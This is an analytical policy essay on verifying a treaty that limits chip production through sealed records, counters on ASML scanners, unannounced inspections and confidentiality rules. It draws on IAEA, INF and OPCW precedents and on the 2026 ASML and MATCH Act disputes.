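Nuclear inspectors tried a mechanical version of sealed records in 1993. *Field Test of Short-Notice Random Inspections for Inventory-Change Verification* (Fishbone, Moussalli and colleagues, 1994) describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse plant in South Carolina that makes reactor fuel from low-enriched uranium. Every working day, the staff put a floppy disk into a computer called the mailbox to record which uranium cylinders had arrived and which fuel assemblies they had finished. The computer sat in a sealed aluminium box with its keyboard inside, so the staff could add entries but not change old ones. They also faxed the data to the IAEA in Vienna.

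IAEA inspectors made eight unannounced visits. They unsealed the box, copied the entries made since their last visit, and compared them with the plant's own lists and with the items in storage. They randomly selected items to measure from those still available.

According to Fishbone and colleagues, a random sample supports a conclusion about everything the plant handled only if every item has a chance of selection, the operator declares each item's contents before knowing which items the inspectors will choose, and the operator does not alter a chosen item before the inspectors measure it.

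Daily codes meet the second condition at least as well as an aluminium box does, and they keep the entries secret until someone opens them. To meet the third, inspectors can put temporary seals on the chosen boxes of wafers, as they did on the fuel assemblies.

The fuel plant had trouble meeting the first condition, which was to keep new assemblies on site long enough for an inspector to have a chance of seeing them. The planned minimum was seven days for most of the test and four days at the end, but the plant packed about 40% of its assemblies for shipment within seven days and about 20% within four because it had deliveries to make. A fab should find this easier, since most wafers stay for weeks or months anyway. Only wafers close to their last layer might leave before anyone could check them.

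The mailbox received about 2,700 entries on some 1,000 assemblies. Fishbone and colleagues report that, after the first weeks, staff made 80% of the assembly entries one day after the event and another 15% after three days, mostly because nobody made entries at weekends. The inspectors needed about three hours after arriving to identify the assemblies they would verify, then tested around five per visit with radiation detectors.

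The records in the mailbox, the plant's lists and the items in storage didn't always match. The plant kept working while the inspectors counted, some items were out of reach, and both the data and the inspectors' software had faults. The inspectors resolved the differences by reading original documents and talking to the staff.

The test showed that the procedure was practical, but nobody was trying to cheat, so it did not show that the procedure would catch a determined cheat. The example fab would also create about as many lot records in one day as the mailbox received in six months, so software would have to do most of the matching.

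The IAEA now lists such visits, called short notice random inspections, as part of its approach to fuel plants. *Introduction of SNRI into an LEU Fabrication Plant*, by Osabe and Okamura, describes how a Japanese plant adopted them in the hope of having fewer scheduled inspections in return.

### Lots that leave no record

For about two decades, inspectors of uranium enrichment plants overlooked the problem of missing records. In 1983 the IAEA, its European counterpart Euratom and six holders of centrifuge technology agreed on how to inspect gas centrifuge plants. Inspectors would check that no declared uranium went missing and that nobody enriched it too far.

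IAEA inspectors had no specific way to notice uranium that an enrichment plant's operator had never declared. An operator could bring in an unlisted cylinder, enrich its contents and take the product away, and the books would still balance. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, note that this gap existed even though the IAEA was visiting such plants up to 17 to 21 times a year. The IAEA began to address the problem in earnest only in 2005. A scanner inspectorate that checked only the lots in the log would likewise miss any lots the operator left out.

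Several checks can reveal unrecorded lots without inspectors seeing process data. Inspectors first read the serial number on every scanner in the fab and compare the list with the toolmakers' sales records.

Each scanner could have a sealed counter that goes up by one whenever the machine exposes a wafer. The IAEA uses a similar device at some reactors, where detectors count used fuel bundles as they move into the storage pool. The IAEA also has electronic seals that log every opening and closing.

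An inspector reads a scanner's counter on two visits. The increase must exactly equal the sum of the sealed wafer counts for that scanner over the same period. The chipmaker can prove this sum without opening any individual count.

Nuclear inspectors don't have that advantage, because they have to weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. In *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010) calculated that measurement error alone would produce a typical discrepancy of 236 kilograms of uranium-235 a year at the largest plant they modelled, while the IAEA wants to detect a loss of 75 kilograms.

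A counter can still leak information if inspectors read it too often. Two readings an hour apart show the scanner's speed, and therefore roughly its dose. Inspectors should read the counters only on visits weeks apart and receive only a status signal in between. Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for enrichment plants whose operators worry about information leaks. Instruments would send a green, yellow, orange or red light to Vienna each day and send the measurements less often. But they point out that a green light doesn't prove the instruments worked properly.

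The daily light would at least limit how many passes go uncounted when a scanner's counter fails. A scanner in the example fab makes about 3,300 passes on an average day, so if its counter failed and nobody noticed until the end of the quarter, inspectors could lose track of up to 300,000 passes.

Inspectors can also count the blank wafers that enter the fab. Over any period,

wafers delivered = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + increase in stock

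At 20 EUV passes per finished wafer, and ignoring tests, the example fab needs 1.2 million blank wafers a year. If they arrive 25 to a box, that is about 130 boxes a day. An undeclared scanner would have no counter, but it would still need wafers, so tracking deliveries would help reveal it. Deliveries wouldn't show whether the fab had given its declared wafers extra passes, so inspectors need the counters too.

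A country with several fabs could cheat on the stock count by moving blank wafers from one fab to another just before inspectors arrive. The IAEA calls this "borrowing" when plants do it with uranium, and responds by inspecting the plants simultaneously or making random visits at short notice. A scanner inspectorate could do the same.

### Watching the gate

Arms control inspectors have counted what leaves a plant without going inside. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of American and Soviet missiles and let each side watch one of the other's plants. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, 24 American inspectors arrived at the missile plant in Votkinsk in July 1988, and 21 Soviet inspectors arrived at a rocket-motor plant in Utah the same day. Up to 30 inspectors could stay at each site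 and monitor the exits around the clock for as long as 13 years.

Votkinsk made this difficult because it still assembled the SS-25, a legal missile that resembled the banned SS-20. Their first stages were physically similar, and their second stages differed in length by only 20 centimetres. The Americans could therefore weigh, measure and X-ray any railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also pick a missile at random and look inside its canister.

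According to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, the inspectors' daily routine was to patrol the plant's 4.7-kilometre perimeter and write their measurements on agreed forms, always with Soviet escorts present. Each month they compiled a report in two originals, one for each side.

The equipment caused more friction than the patrols. In March 1990 the two governments disagreed about whether the American X-ray machine was ready when a missile was due to leave. The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* calls the dispute a rare low point. The Los Angeles Times (1989) had reported that American monitoring sometimes amounted to technological "overkill" and that complex instruments had caused delays.

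The arrangement survived these problems and the end of the Soviet Union. DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the American defence agency that ran the monitoring, dates the end of the INF inspections to May 31, 2001. Monitoring at Votkinsk continued under START, a later treaty that didn't allow X-ray images. Under START, monitors measured and looked at each canister and recorded a unique number on each missile. The US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, an annex to START, gave them the right to confirm that the declared items, and no others, left the plant. A scanner treaty faces the same problem of checking that declarations are complete.

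Gate monitors at a fab could count boxes of blank wafers going in and finished wafers coming out without seeing any machines. They would be less successful than the missile inspectors at stopping smuggling, because a missile needs a railcar, whereas 1,000 finished wafers fit into 40 boxes of 25, each small enough to fit in the boot of a car. A gate count is therefore better at detecting large-scale hidden production than at catching a few hundred stray wafers.

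### Unannounced visits

To find wafer lots that the chipmaker meant to leave out of the log, an inspector inside the fab can note which lot is on a scanner and check whether a code sent before the visit covers it.

Daily codes are too slow for this, because the chipmaker could wait until an inspector had seen the lot and then add it to that evening's log. The fab would need to seal a short start entry, with the lot number and wafer count, before it exposed the first wafer. Lots often wait in a queue at the scanner, so there should be time. The fab could send a code every five minutes, each with the same number of places. At 64 bytes each, a year of these codes would take up less than 7 MB.

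Staff could hide unrecorded work while an inspector is on the way from the gate to the scanner. At centrifuge plants, the 1983 agreement requires operators to admit inspectors to the halls within two hours. Plants of moderate size must do this between 4 and 12 times a year. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, explains that the negotiators wanted credible inspections that would also protect sensitive information and limit the burden on operators. Once inside, inspectors may look around, measure radiation, take samples and check seals. A two-hour delay is tolerable there because operators can't easily remove the signs of forbidden enrichment. A scanner can finish a lot in six and a half minutes, so in two hours it could finish 18 lots and the staff could remove any unrecorded ones.

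Boyer, Gordon and Jo faced a similar problem with undeclared cylinders, which an operator might disconnect while inspectors waited. They suggest cameras that the IAEA could switch on when an inspection begins. A fab could mount a camera over the opening where each scanner receives its wafers, angled so that it shows only the boxes. A visit might then go as follows:

1. The inspectors arrive at the gate, switch on the cameras and note the last code the inspectorate received.
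2. Within two hours, they reach the scanners and see from the recordings which box was at each machine when they arrived.
3. For each busy scanner, the chipmaker opens the lot number and wafer count in the matching start entry. For each idle one, it opens the commitment that no lot had started.
4. The inspectors seal a few of the boxes and count the wafers.

If a scanner printed a lot that no earlier code covers, the chipmaker has broken the rules, whatever it adds to the log later.

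The value of these visits depends on how the chipmaker cheats. Suppose the example fab prints secretly during a tenth of each scanner's downtime, spread evenly over the year. Each scanner then has a 4% chance of running an unrecorded lot at any moment. If the secret runs on different scanners are independent, a visit that checks all 20 scanners has a 1 − 0.96^20 = 56% chance of catching at least one unrecorded lot.

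A short burst is much harder to catch. For cheating that lasts T days out of a possible T0, Boyer, Gordon and Jo give the chance of detection with r random visits as

1 − (1 − T/T0)^r

In their example, an operator needs 19 days out of 351 to make a significant amount of undeclared low-enriched uranium, and 13 visits a year give the IAEA about a 50% chance of catching it. If the example fab hid one scanner's work for a week, there would be only a 21% chance that at least one of 12 visits a year fell in that week. If the fab could run all 20 scanners through their entire downtime, which no real fab could quite do, it could make 20,000 extra passes in about 11 hours. Twelve visits a year would have a 1.5% chance of catching that.

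Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues similarly judge that unannounced inspections for enrichment to weapons grade work only where producing a significant amount takes 20 to 30 days, which is likely only in small plants. For large plants, they recommend permanently installed instruments. Scanner monitoring would likewise have to rely mostly on the sealed counters. Inspectors would visit mainly to check the counters' seals and to catch anyone who cheats steadily.

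### What inspectors may see inside

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most detailed rules on protecting secrets during on-site inspections. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site it suspects. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows the inspected state to use "managed access". The state may remove papers, cover equipment, switch off displays and log off computers. It may also limit chemical analysis to checking whether the listed chemicals are present. If there are many buildings, it may ask inspectors to visit only a certain number or percentage of them, but the inspectors choose which.

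In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

These rules would suit a fab. Staff could cover the screens that show recipes and leave the serial plates, counters, seals and wafer boxes visible. If the chipmaker let inspectors examine only 5 of its 20 scanners per visit, chosen at random, the inspectors would have a 25% chance of examining a particular machine with a broken seal. Over four visits, with a new random choice each time, the chance would rise to 68%.

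The convention's timetable would be too slow for a fab. The inspected state learns the location at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let the team in. The convention's exit checks also exempt people and their private cars, which makes more sense for chemical weapons than for wafers. A scanner treaty would do better to adopt the chemical convention's rules on covering sensitive items and the two-hour limit used at centrifuge plants.

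Governments also have little experience with these challenge procedures. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called such a request "uncharted territory" more than twenty years after the convention came into force. Governments may hesitate to make a formal accusation, but routine random visits don't imply that anyone is under suspicion.

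### Innocent gaps

Honest fabs will produce mismatches too. The most likely causes are these:

| Cause | What inspectors notice | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Rework: the fab strips a faulty layer of resist and prints it again | More passes than the finished wafers need | A proof that two records have the same lot and mask, without showing either |
| Test wafers | Blank wafers go in but no product comes out | The wafers themselves, or a count of scrapped ones |
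| Aborted exposures: the scanner stops partway through a lot | Fewer passes than the start entry promised | An error entry sealed the same day |
| Maintenance: an engineer exposes wafers after a repair | Passes on a scanner declared idle | ASML's confirmation that it serviced the machine that day |

Clear definitions would prevent some of these disputes. If the treaty counts a pass as soon as the scanner exposes any part of a wafer, the counter and the log can treat an aborted lot the same way. The maintenance software should also give every test exposure a numbered record, or each repair will leave a gap.

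Rework and test wafers matter when inspectors compare passes with finished wafers, but they don't affect the comparison between counter and log, because both include every exposure. A rival who saw a high rework rate would know that a process is in trouble, so instead of reporting that rate, the chipmaker could report one combined figure for all passes that didn't end up in a product.

That figure needs checking because a chipmaker could hide production by recording it as test wafers. The IAEA warns that a nuclear operator can similarly use unverified entries for waste and discarded material to set the discrepancy in its accounts to any value. Inspectors should therefore pick some test and scrap entries at random and ask to see the wafers, which the fab would have to keep for an agreed time.

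The inspectorate also has to decide how large a discrepancy must be before it asks questions. The IAEA typically tests whether a discrepancy is more than two or three standard deviations from zero. Suppose 20 fabs report every quarter, which makes 80 comparisons a year. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a limit of two standard deviations would raise about four false alarms a year, and a limit of three would raise one every four or five years. But the wider limit leaves more room to cheat. If the example fab's combined figure normally varied by 0.3% of its quarterly passes, which is only a guess, three standard deviations would be 54,000 passes, enough for 2,700 finished wafers.

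If inspectors find one wrong record, they should draw a larger sample before accusing the chipmaker of cheating. Suppose honest slips affect one record in 10,000, and inspectors find one wrong record among 300. They could open another 3,000, as the IAEA does on a smaller scale when it draws a follow-up sample after finding a defect. An honest fab would have three or more wrong records in that sample only about 0.4% of the time. A fab that had falsified one record in 300 would have about ten, and would have fewer than three only 0.3% of the time. The direction of the errors also helps distinguish the two, because honest slips should sometimes overstate the wafer count, while a chipmaker hiding output has no reason to do so.

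Discrepancies that are all in the same direction can still come from honest errors. The South Carolina fuel plant that tested the mailbox later had a run of apparent uranium losses. Coleman (2019), in *Resolution of an Inventory Difference Loss Trend Caused by Holdup Non-Destructive Assay*, traces the trend to the way the plant measured uranium left behind in its equipment. Similarly, if a scanner counter sometimes counted a wafer twice, an honest fab's discrepancies would add up each quarter and look like increasingly strong evidence of cheating. Before opening more records, inspectors could run a second counter beside the first for a month and see whether the two agree.

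## Setting rules for those who receive the reports

A treaty could have the codes, totals and counter readings sent to an international inspectorate, the toolmaker, the chipmaker's own government or a neutral accountant. Each would start with different knowledge and answer to different courts.

| Collector | What it already knows | Whose law can compel it | Who would distrust it |
|---|---|---|---|
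| Toolmaker, here ASML | Where its machines are and roughly how busy | Dutch law; American law too, because of American parts | China; its own customers |
| Chipmaker's government | Tax, subsidy and licence filings | Its own | Rival governments |
| Neutral accountant | Nothing at first | That of its home country | Governments at odds with that country |
| International inspectorate | Nothing until the treaty starts | Only the treaty, if it has immunity | Chipmakers, which couldn't sue it after a leak |

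ASML could start soonest. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) report in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* that ASML keeps about 10,000 support engineers in its customers' fabs, working 12-hour shifts day and night. They would probably notice if a fab's declared output didn't fit the state of its machines. But ASML can't report on scanners from Nikon, Canon or the new Shanghai company. It also relies on light sources from Cymer in California, and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that such parts could give the United States legal authority over Dutch-made scanners. A Chinese chipmaker would therefore have to assume that anything ASML collected might reach the US government.

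A government can fine its own chipmakers and search their offices, which none of the other three can do. American nuclear companies already deal with the IAEA partly through their own regulator, the NRC. A company that wants special treatment for sensitive information has to identify the document and give its reasons, and the NRC weighs the company's competitive position against the country's duty to cooperate with the IAEA. If a government made that kind of decision about its own chipmaker, rival states would suspect it of favouritism. Foreign-owned fabs are another problem. If each government collected reports from the fabs on its soil, Beijing would receive the figures of Samsung and SK Hynix, two Korean firms that make memory chips in China.

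Taiwan is even harder to include, because China would oppose any treaty that treated Taiwan as a state. The IAEA has dealt with this problem since the 1970s by inspecting Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States. A scanner treaty would need a similar arrangement to cover TSMC.

An accounting firm, like the one that compiles SEMI's sales statistics, has no right to enter a fab, and a court in its home country could order it to hand over its files. The largest accounting firms are also networks of national partnerships. In 2012 the SEC, the American stock market regulator, brought a case against their Chinese affiliates for withholding audit papers, and the affiliates replied that Chinese law forbade them to share the papers.

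An inspectorate seems the best choice for the main role, since a treaty can give it access to every party's fabs and immunity from every party's courts. In supporting roles, ASML would confirm serial numbers, governments would enforce the duty to report, and the accountant could hold one of the escrow keys.

The inspectorate should employ its own staff instead of borrowing them from governments. UNSCOM, the United Nations commission that searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s, relied heavily on borrowed experts. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections to spy on Iraq. By the end of that year the Security Council had replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were UN employees.

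### Other uses for the same figures

Many officials with no role in the treaty, especially those who work on export controls, would like to see a chipmaker's pass counts. In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute estimated how many advanced chips China could make with immersion DUV machines. ASML shipped 129 machines of the relevant type in 2024, and the institute assumes that about 70% of them, or roughly 90, went to Chinese buyers. At 275 wafers an hour, each machine could make at most 2.4 million passes a year.

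Together, all 90 could therefore make at most about 217 million passes. If they ran for 60% of the year, like the scanners in the example fab, the total would be about 130 million. Treaty reports would replace this guess with an exact figure for each fab.

The institute wants the United States and its allies to stop ASML from servicing the machines in China that can make near-frontier chips. It says these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. An official who had the treaty reports would know which fabs to cut off from servicing first.

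Trade officials could also use the reports. If a country's fabs were running at 60% of capacity, a rival's trade ministry could present that as proof of subsidised overcapacity and impose tariffs before the surplus chips arrived. The United States opened a trade investigation into China's older-generation chips in December 2024, and officials need evidence such as capacity figures to make such a case. A government planning subsidies would want the same figures to see which types of fab were full.

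Some people would go further and sell scanners only to approved buyers. Van Gerven (2026), in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, describes a proposal to restrict ASML's most advanced machines to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully and under democratic control. The proposal mainly targets a chip venture that Elon Musk is planning. Van Gerven opposes it and argues that only international agreements can put meaningful limits on AI. A chipmaker that feared such a rule would be reluctant to report anything that might help enforce it.

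The treaty should allow the reports to serve only as evidence about treaty duties, and bar governments from using them in decisions on export licences, tariffs or subsidies. The ban has to cover the chipmaker's own copies too. In 1961, the US Supreme Court let the Federal Trade Commission demand a paper company's file copies of its confidential census returns, because the law protected only the originals held by the Census Bureau. Congress extended the protection to the copies the following year.

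Even a carefully worded ban would be hard to enforce, because an official who has seen a figure can act on it and give a different reason. Sending other states only broad ranges would protect the exact figures better than a ban.

### The accusation against ASML and the MATCH Act

Two disputes in 2026 show how much pressure a collector would face. In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told ASML executives that Washington believed one of their EUV machines could be operating in China. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) recounts the dispute, which Bloomberg first reported. ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component specially designed for one. It added that the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need constant servicing, so nobody could easily move or run one without ASML knowing.

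The Commerce Department didn't answer when Bloomberg asked for proof. Officials who spoke anonymously said they had signs that ASML was acting in bad faith, but called their information too sensitive to share. Gilli and colleagues wrote in late July that no supporting evidence had become public, and none appears to have come out since.

A scanner treaty could have helped ASML here. It has sold only a few hundred EUV machines, so inspectors could match each serial number to a machine in a known fab. Sealed counters would show which machines were running. This would settle whether a complete machine was missing, though it wouldn't rule out smuggled components. But if ASML had collected the usage reports itself, the officials who accused it of bad faith would have had a reason to demand its customers' data.

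The second dispute is about a bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match Washington's export controls on China, and if they didn't, the United States would restrict their equipment makers itself (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) put the ASML sales at risk at up to $9 billion under an earlier version of the bill, which would have banned both sales and servicing in China.

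*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that China objected in July, when US lawmakers moved to put three export-control measures into the annual defence bill. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government also objected in November, calling the bill's reach unacceptable between partners. Later that month Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, told parliament that if the bill passed he would ask Washington not to enforce it. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling the bill "extremely unwise" in early December.

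Congress is nevertheless close to passing the MATCH Act. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported on December 3 that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee supported the chip measures. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed to attach the act and two other bills to the defence package. The act was not yet law as of December 4. Negotiators had softened its servicing rule, so ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of facing an outright ban.

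A permission system makes usage figures more sensitive than a ban would. Under a ban, an honest report from a Chinese fab couldn't change whether ASML services its machines. If American officials decide case by case, a report of heavy use could lead them to refuse the fab's next service. The same law might also reduce ASML's presence in Chinese fabs, and the company would then lose some of the knowledge that makes it useful to inspectors.

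### Laws that could block a report

A chipmaker that wanted to cooperate might still break the law at home, because laws meant to stop theft and leaks could unintentionally cover treaty reports.

**South Korea** keeps a list of "national core technologies", which includes advanced memory and logic processes. Under its industrial technology law, a company that developed such a technology with state money needs government approval before sending it abroad. Other companies have to notify the government, which can step in. Illegal transfers of core technology can bring at least three years in prison and, since July 2025, fines of up to 6.5 billion won. A pass count alone probably isn't a core technology, but a lot record showing dose and overlay corrections might well be.

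Under a 2022 amendment to Taiwan's National Security Act, anyone who obtains trade secrets in "core key technologies" for a foreign power faces five to twelve years in prison. These technologies include chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres and below. A TSMC engineer who opened a record for an inspectorate with Chinese members would want written assurance that this wasn't a crime.

**China**'s Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A treaty inspectorate is not a court or law enforcement agency, but a cautious chipmaker would still ask for approval first. Companies also need a security review before they export data that the authorities class as important. The law provides for requests under treaties that China has joined, so Beijing could approve scanner reports without changing the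 law.

Each country could deal with these problems in the law that puts the treaty into effect, by listing the fields a chipmaker may send and protecting the staff who send them. The list should be short. Daily codes and total passes could go abroad automatically, while opened lot records might stay in the fab for inspectors to read.

Competition law also restricts what rivals may learn about each other. Publishing a total can amount to an exchange between rivals, though sending a report only to an inspectorate does not. In 1992 the European Commission banned a scheme that let tractor makers in the United Kingdom follow one another's sales, even though the data came from official vehicle registration forms and the makers had not agreed on prices. The Commission objected because so few companies dominated the market that each could use the detailed data to watch the others. The EU's highest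 court upheld the decision in 1998.

American regulators used to publish a rule of thumb for surveys of this kind in health care. A survey was normally safe if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed to each figure and none supplied more than 25% of it. The regulators withdrew the rule in 2023 as too lenient. A Korean EUV total would have failed even that test because it would have only two contributors. A world total might have failed because of TSMC's share, and any quarterly figure published 30 days after the quarter ended would have been too recent.

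Chipmakers have particular reason to be careful about antitrust law, since Samsung agreed in 2005 to pay a $300 million fine in the United States for fixing memory prices with its competitors. Firms will want a legal exemption before they calculate a joint total. Since 1975 a US law has given oil companies similar protection, in the form of a defence against antitrust charges when they take part in the International Energy Agency's emergency oil-sharing plans under government supervision.

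### How inspectors keep secrets, and what happens when they don't

The chemical weapons treaty has the most complete rules to borrow from. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* requires the organisation to request only the minimum it needs, and lets a state mark anything it supplies as confidential. Inspectors may not record information they come across by chance that is unrelated to the treaty. Plans and photographs needed only for one site can stay locked up there. A state gets at least 30 days' notice before a staff member receives clearance to see its confidential information.

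Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it. The annex also bars former staff indefinitely from revealing confidential information to unauthorised people. For scanner records, five years is about long enough for a manufacturing process to lose much of its value, though a chipmaker would surely prefer the indefinite ban.

The OPCW's confidentiality policy (2019) has three levels of secrecy, uses codes in place of facility names, and requires a log of who has seen each item and when. The OPCW sets the level partly by how much disclosure could damage a commercial firm. The policy also covers the fact that staff can produce something more sensitive than their sources by combining them. A scanner inspectorate needs the same rule, because a file with both passes and exposure-hours would deserve a higher level than either figure alone.

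Copying the convention's practice of routinely giving every member the other members' declarations would be a mistake. Under the policy, a state's need to see them is not open to question. This is tolerable when a declaration gives only a range of tonnes, but in a scanner treaty the same practice would give the governments of rival chipmakers exact pass counts for each fab.

The OPCW's director-general must investigate a suspected leak when there are enough signs of a violation or when a member state alleges one. The director-general disciplines staff who broke the rules, and in serious cases can lift their immunity so a national court can try them. If a leak leads to a dispute between a state and the organisation, a special commission hears it.

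The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, and the annex gives companies no right to start an investigation. A chipmaker whose dose settings reached a competitor would have to persuade its government to complain, and even then it might receive no compensation. A scanner treaty could let companies bring complaints themselves and set up a fund, financed by the member states, to pay for proven losses. Proof would be difficult, since a rival that lowers its dose may have found the lower setting on its own, but access logs and narrow openings would limit the number of suspects.

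The IAEA must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets", and staff may share what they learn only with colleagues whom the director general has authorised. Its standard agreements with states allow it to give specific information to its Board of Governors, but only as far as the agency's work requires. A state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design documents on its territory instead of taking them away.

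Iran has argued for years that the agency breaks these rules. In a letter published as the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021), it complained that Western media had obtained confidential reports before the board met to discuss them. It said more than 1,000 people could access the website where the agency posts such reports, and that the reports gave amounts of nuclear material down to the gram when Iran's agreement called for summaries. It also accused a former senior official of breaking the duty of secrecy, and asked for a confidentiality commission like the OPCW's.

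This is Iran's account, and Iran had an interest in discrediting inspectors who were investigating its undeclared nuclear material. But the complaint about the website is about an ordinary weakness that any inspectorate could have. Once hundreds of officials in dozens of countries can open a report, it is hard to find out who leaked it. Summaries with a few rounded figures would do less harm when they leaked.

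### The biological weapons protocol

Commercial secrecy is often blamed for the failure of an attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans germ weapons. In 1995 the convention's members began to negotiate a protocol that would require declarations from laboratories and drug plants and allow visits to them. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a compromise text in March 2001. On July 25 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it and said that changes couldn't save it. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no inspectors.

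Mahley said that the protocol would put confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had lobbied against routine visits, partly because a competitor could learn a lot from a sample of a production strain. He also argued that the protocol would not make cheating easier to detect, because the same equipment can make vaccines or weapons and a small plant can be enough to make weapons. The US government had its own secrets to protect in its biodefence programme, and it worried that other countries would use the protocol to weaken export controls.

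Business secrets were probably not the decisive obstacle, because the confidentiality rules were not among the hardest parts to negotiate. Well before the negotiations ended, a draft had only four disputed passages in its confidentiality article and six more in the related annex. European governments with large drug industries also supported the chairman's text.

Secrecy probably did more damage indirectly. To satisfy industry, negotiators had let the visited state decide how much visitors could see on routine visits, which made it easier to argue that the visits would catch nobody. Negotiators of a scanner treaty could make the same mistake if they gave up the counters or the random openings to win the industry's consent. Scanners are easier to verify, though, because a fab can't hide one as easily as a laboratory can hide a flask.

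### Would chipmakers and states agree?

Chipmakers and governments have good reasons to refuse. A chipmaker can't take back a leaked recipe, and under rules like the OPCW's it would have no claim to compensation. TSMC left an industry survey over far less, and in 2021 chipmakers withheld customer names from the US government even when it threatened to compel disclosure. China would also lose some secrecy, because American estimates of its chip output now depend on guesses about how busy its scanners are. Congress is about to tighten controls, so Chinese officials could reasonably expect any figure they supplied to be used in the next round. The United States and its allies lead in chipmaking, and a cap might freeze or shrink that lead.

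But companies and governments have accepted intrusive checks when refusing would have meant losing a market. The American chemical industry's main trade group helped shape the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to ratify it. The convention restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries outside it, and the group estimated that staying out could cost American companies as much as $600 million a year in sales.

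China gave way in a similar dispute over audits. For more than a decade it refused to let American regulators inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove these companies from American exchanges if China kept refusing for three years. China signed an agreement in August 2022, and that December the regulators said they had gained complete access for the first time. Their inspectors worked in Hong Kong, which may have made the access easier for China to accept.

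In both cases, the other side could credibly impose a specific loss. The halt on unmonitored production in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be such a loss, but only for countries that have already signed, so it can't explain why a chipmaking state would join.

Servicing might be a better incentive. A treaty could guarantee that any fab that reports honestly keeps its access to spare parts and ASML's engineers. For a Chinese fab with dozens of immersion machines, that could be worth more than keeping its pass counts secret. The United States would have to give up the power to refuse servicing permits to those fabs, a power the MATCH Act would write into law.
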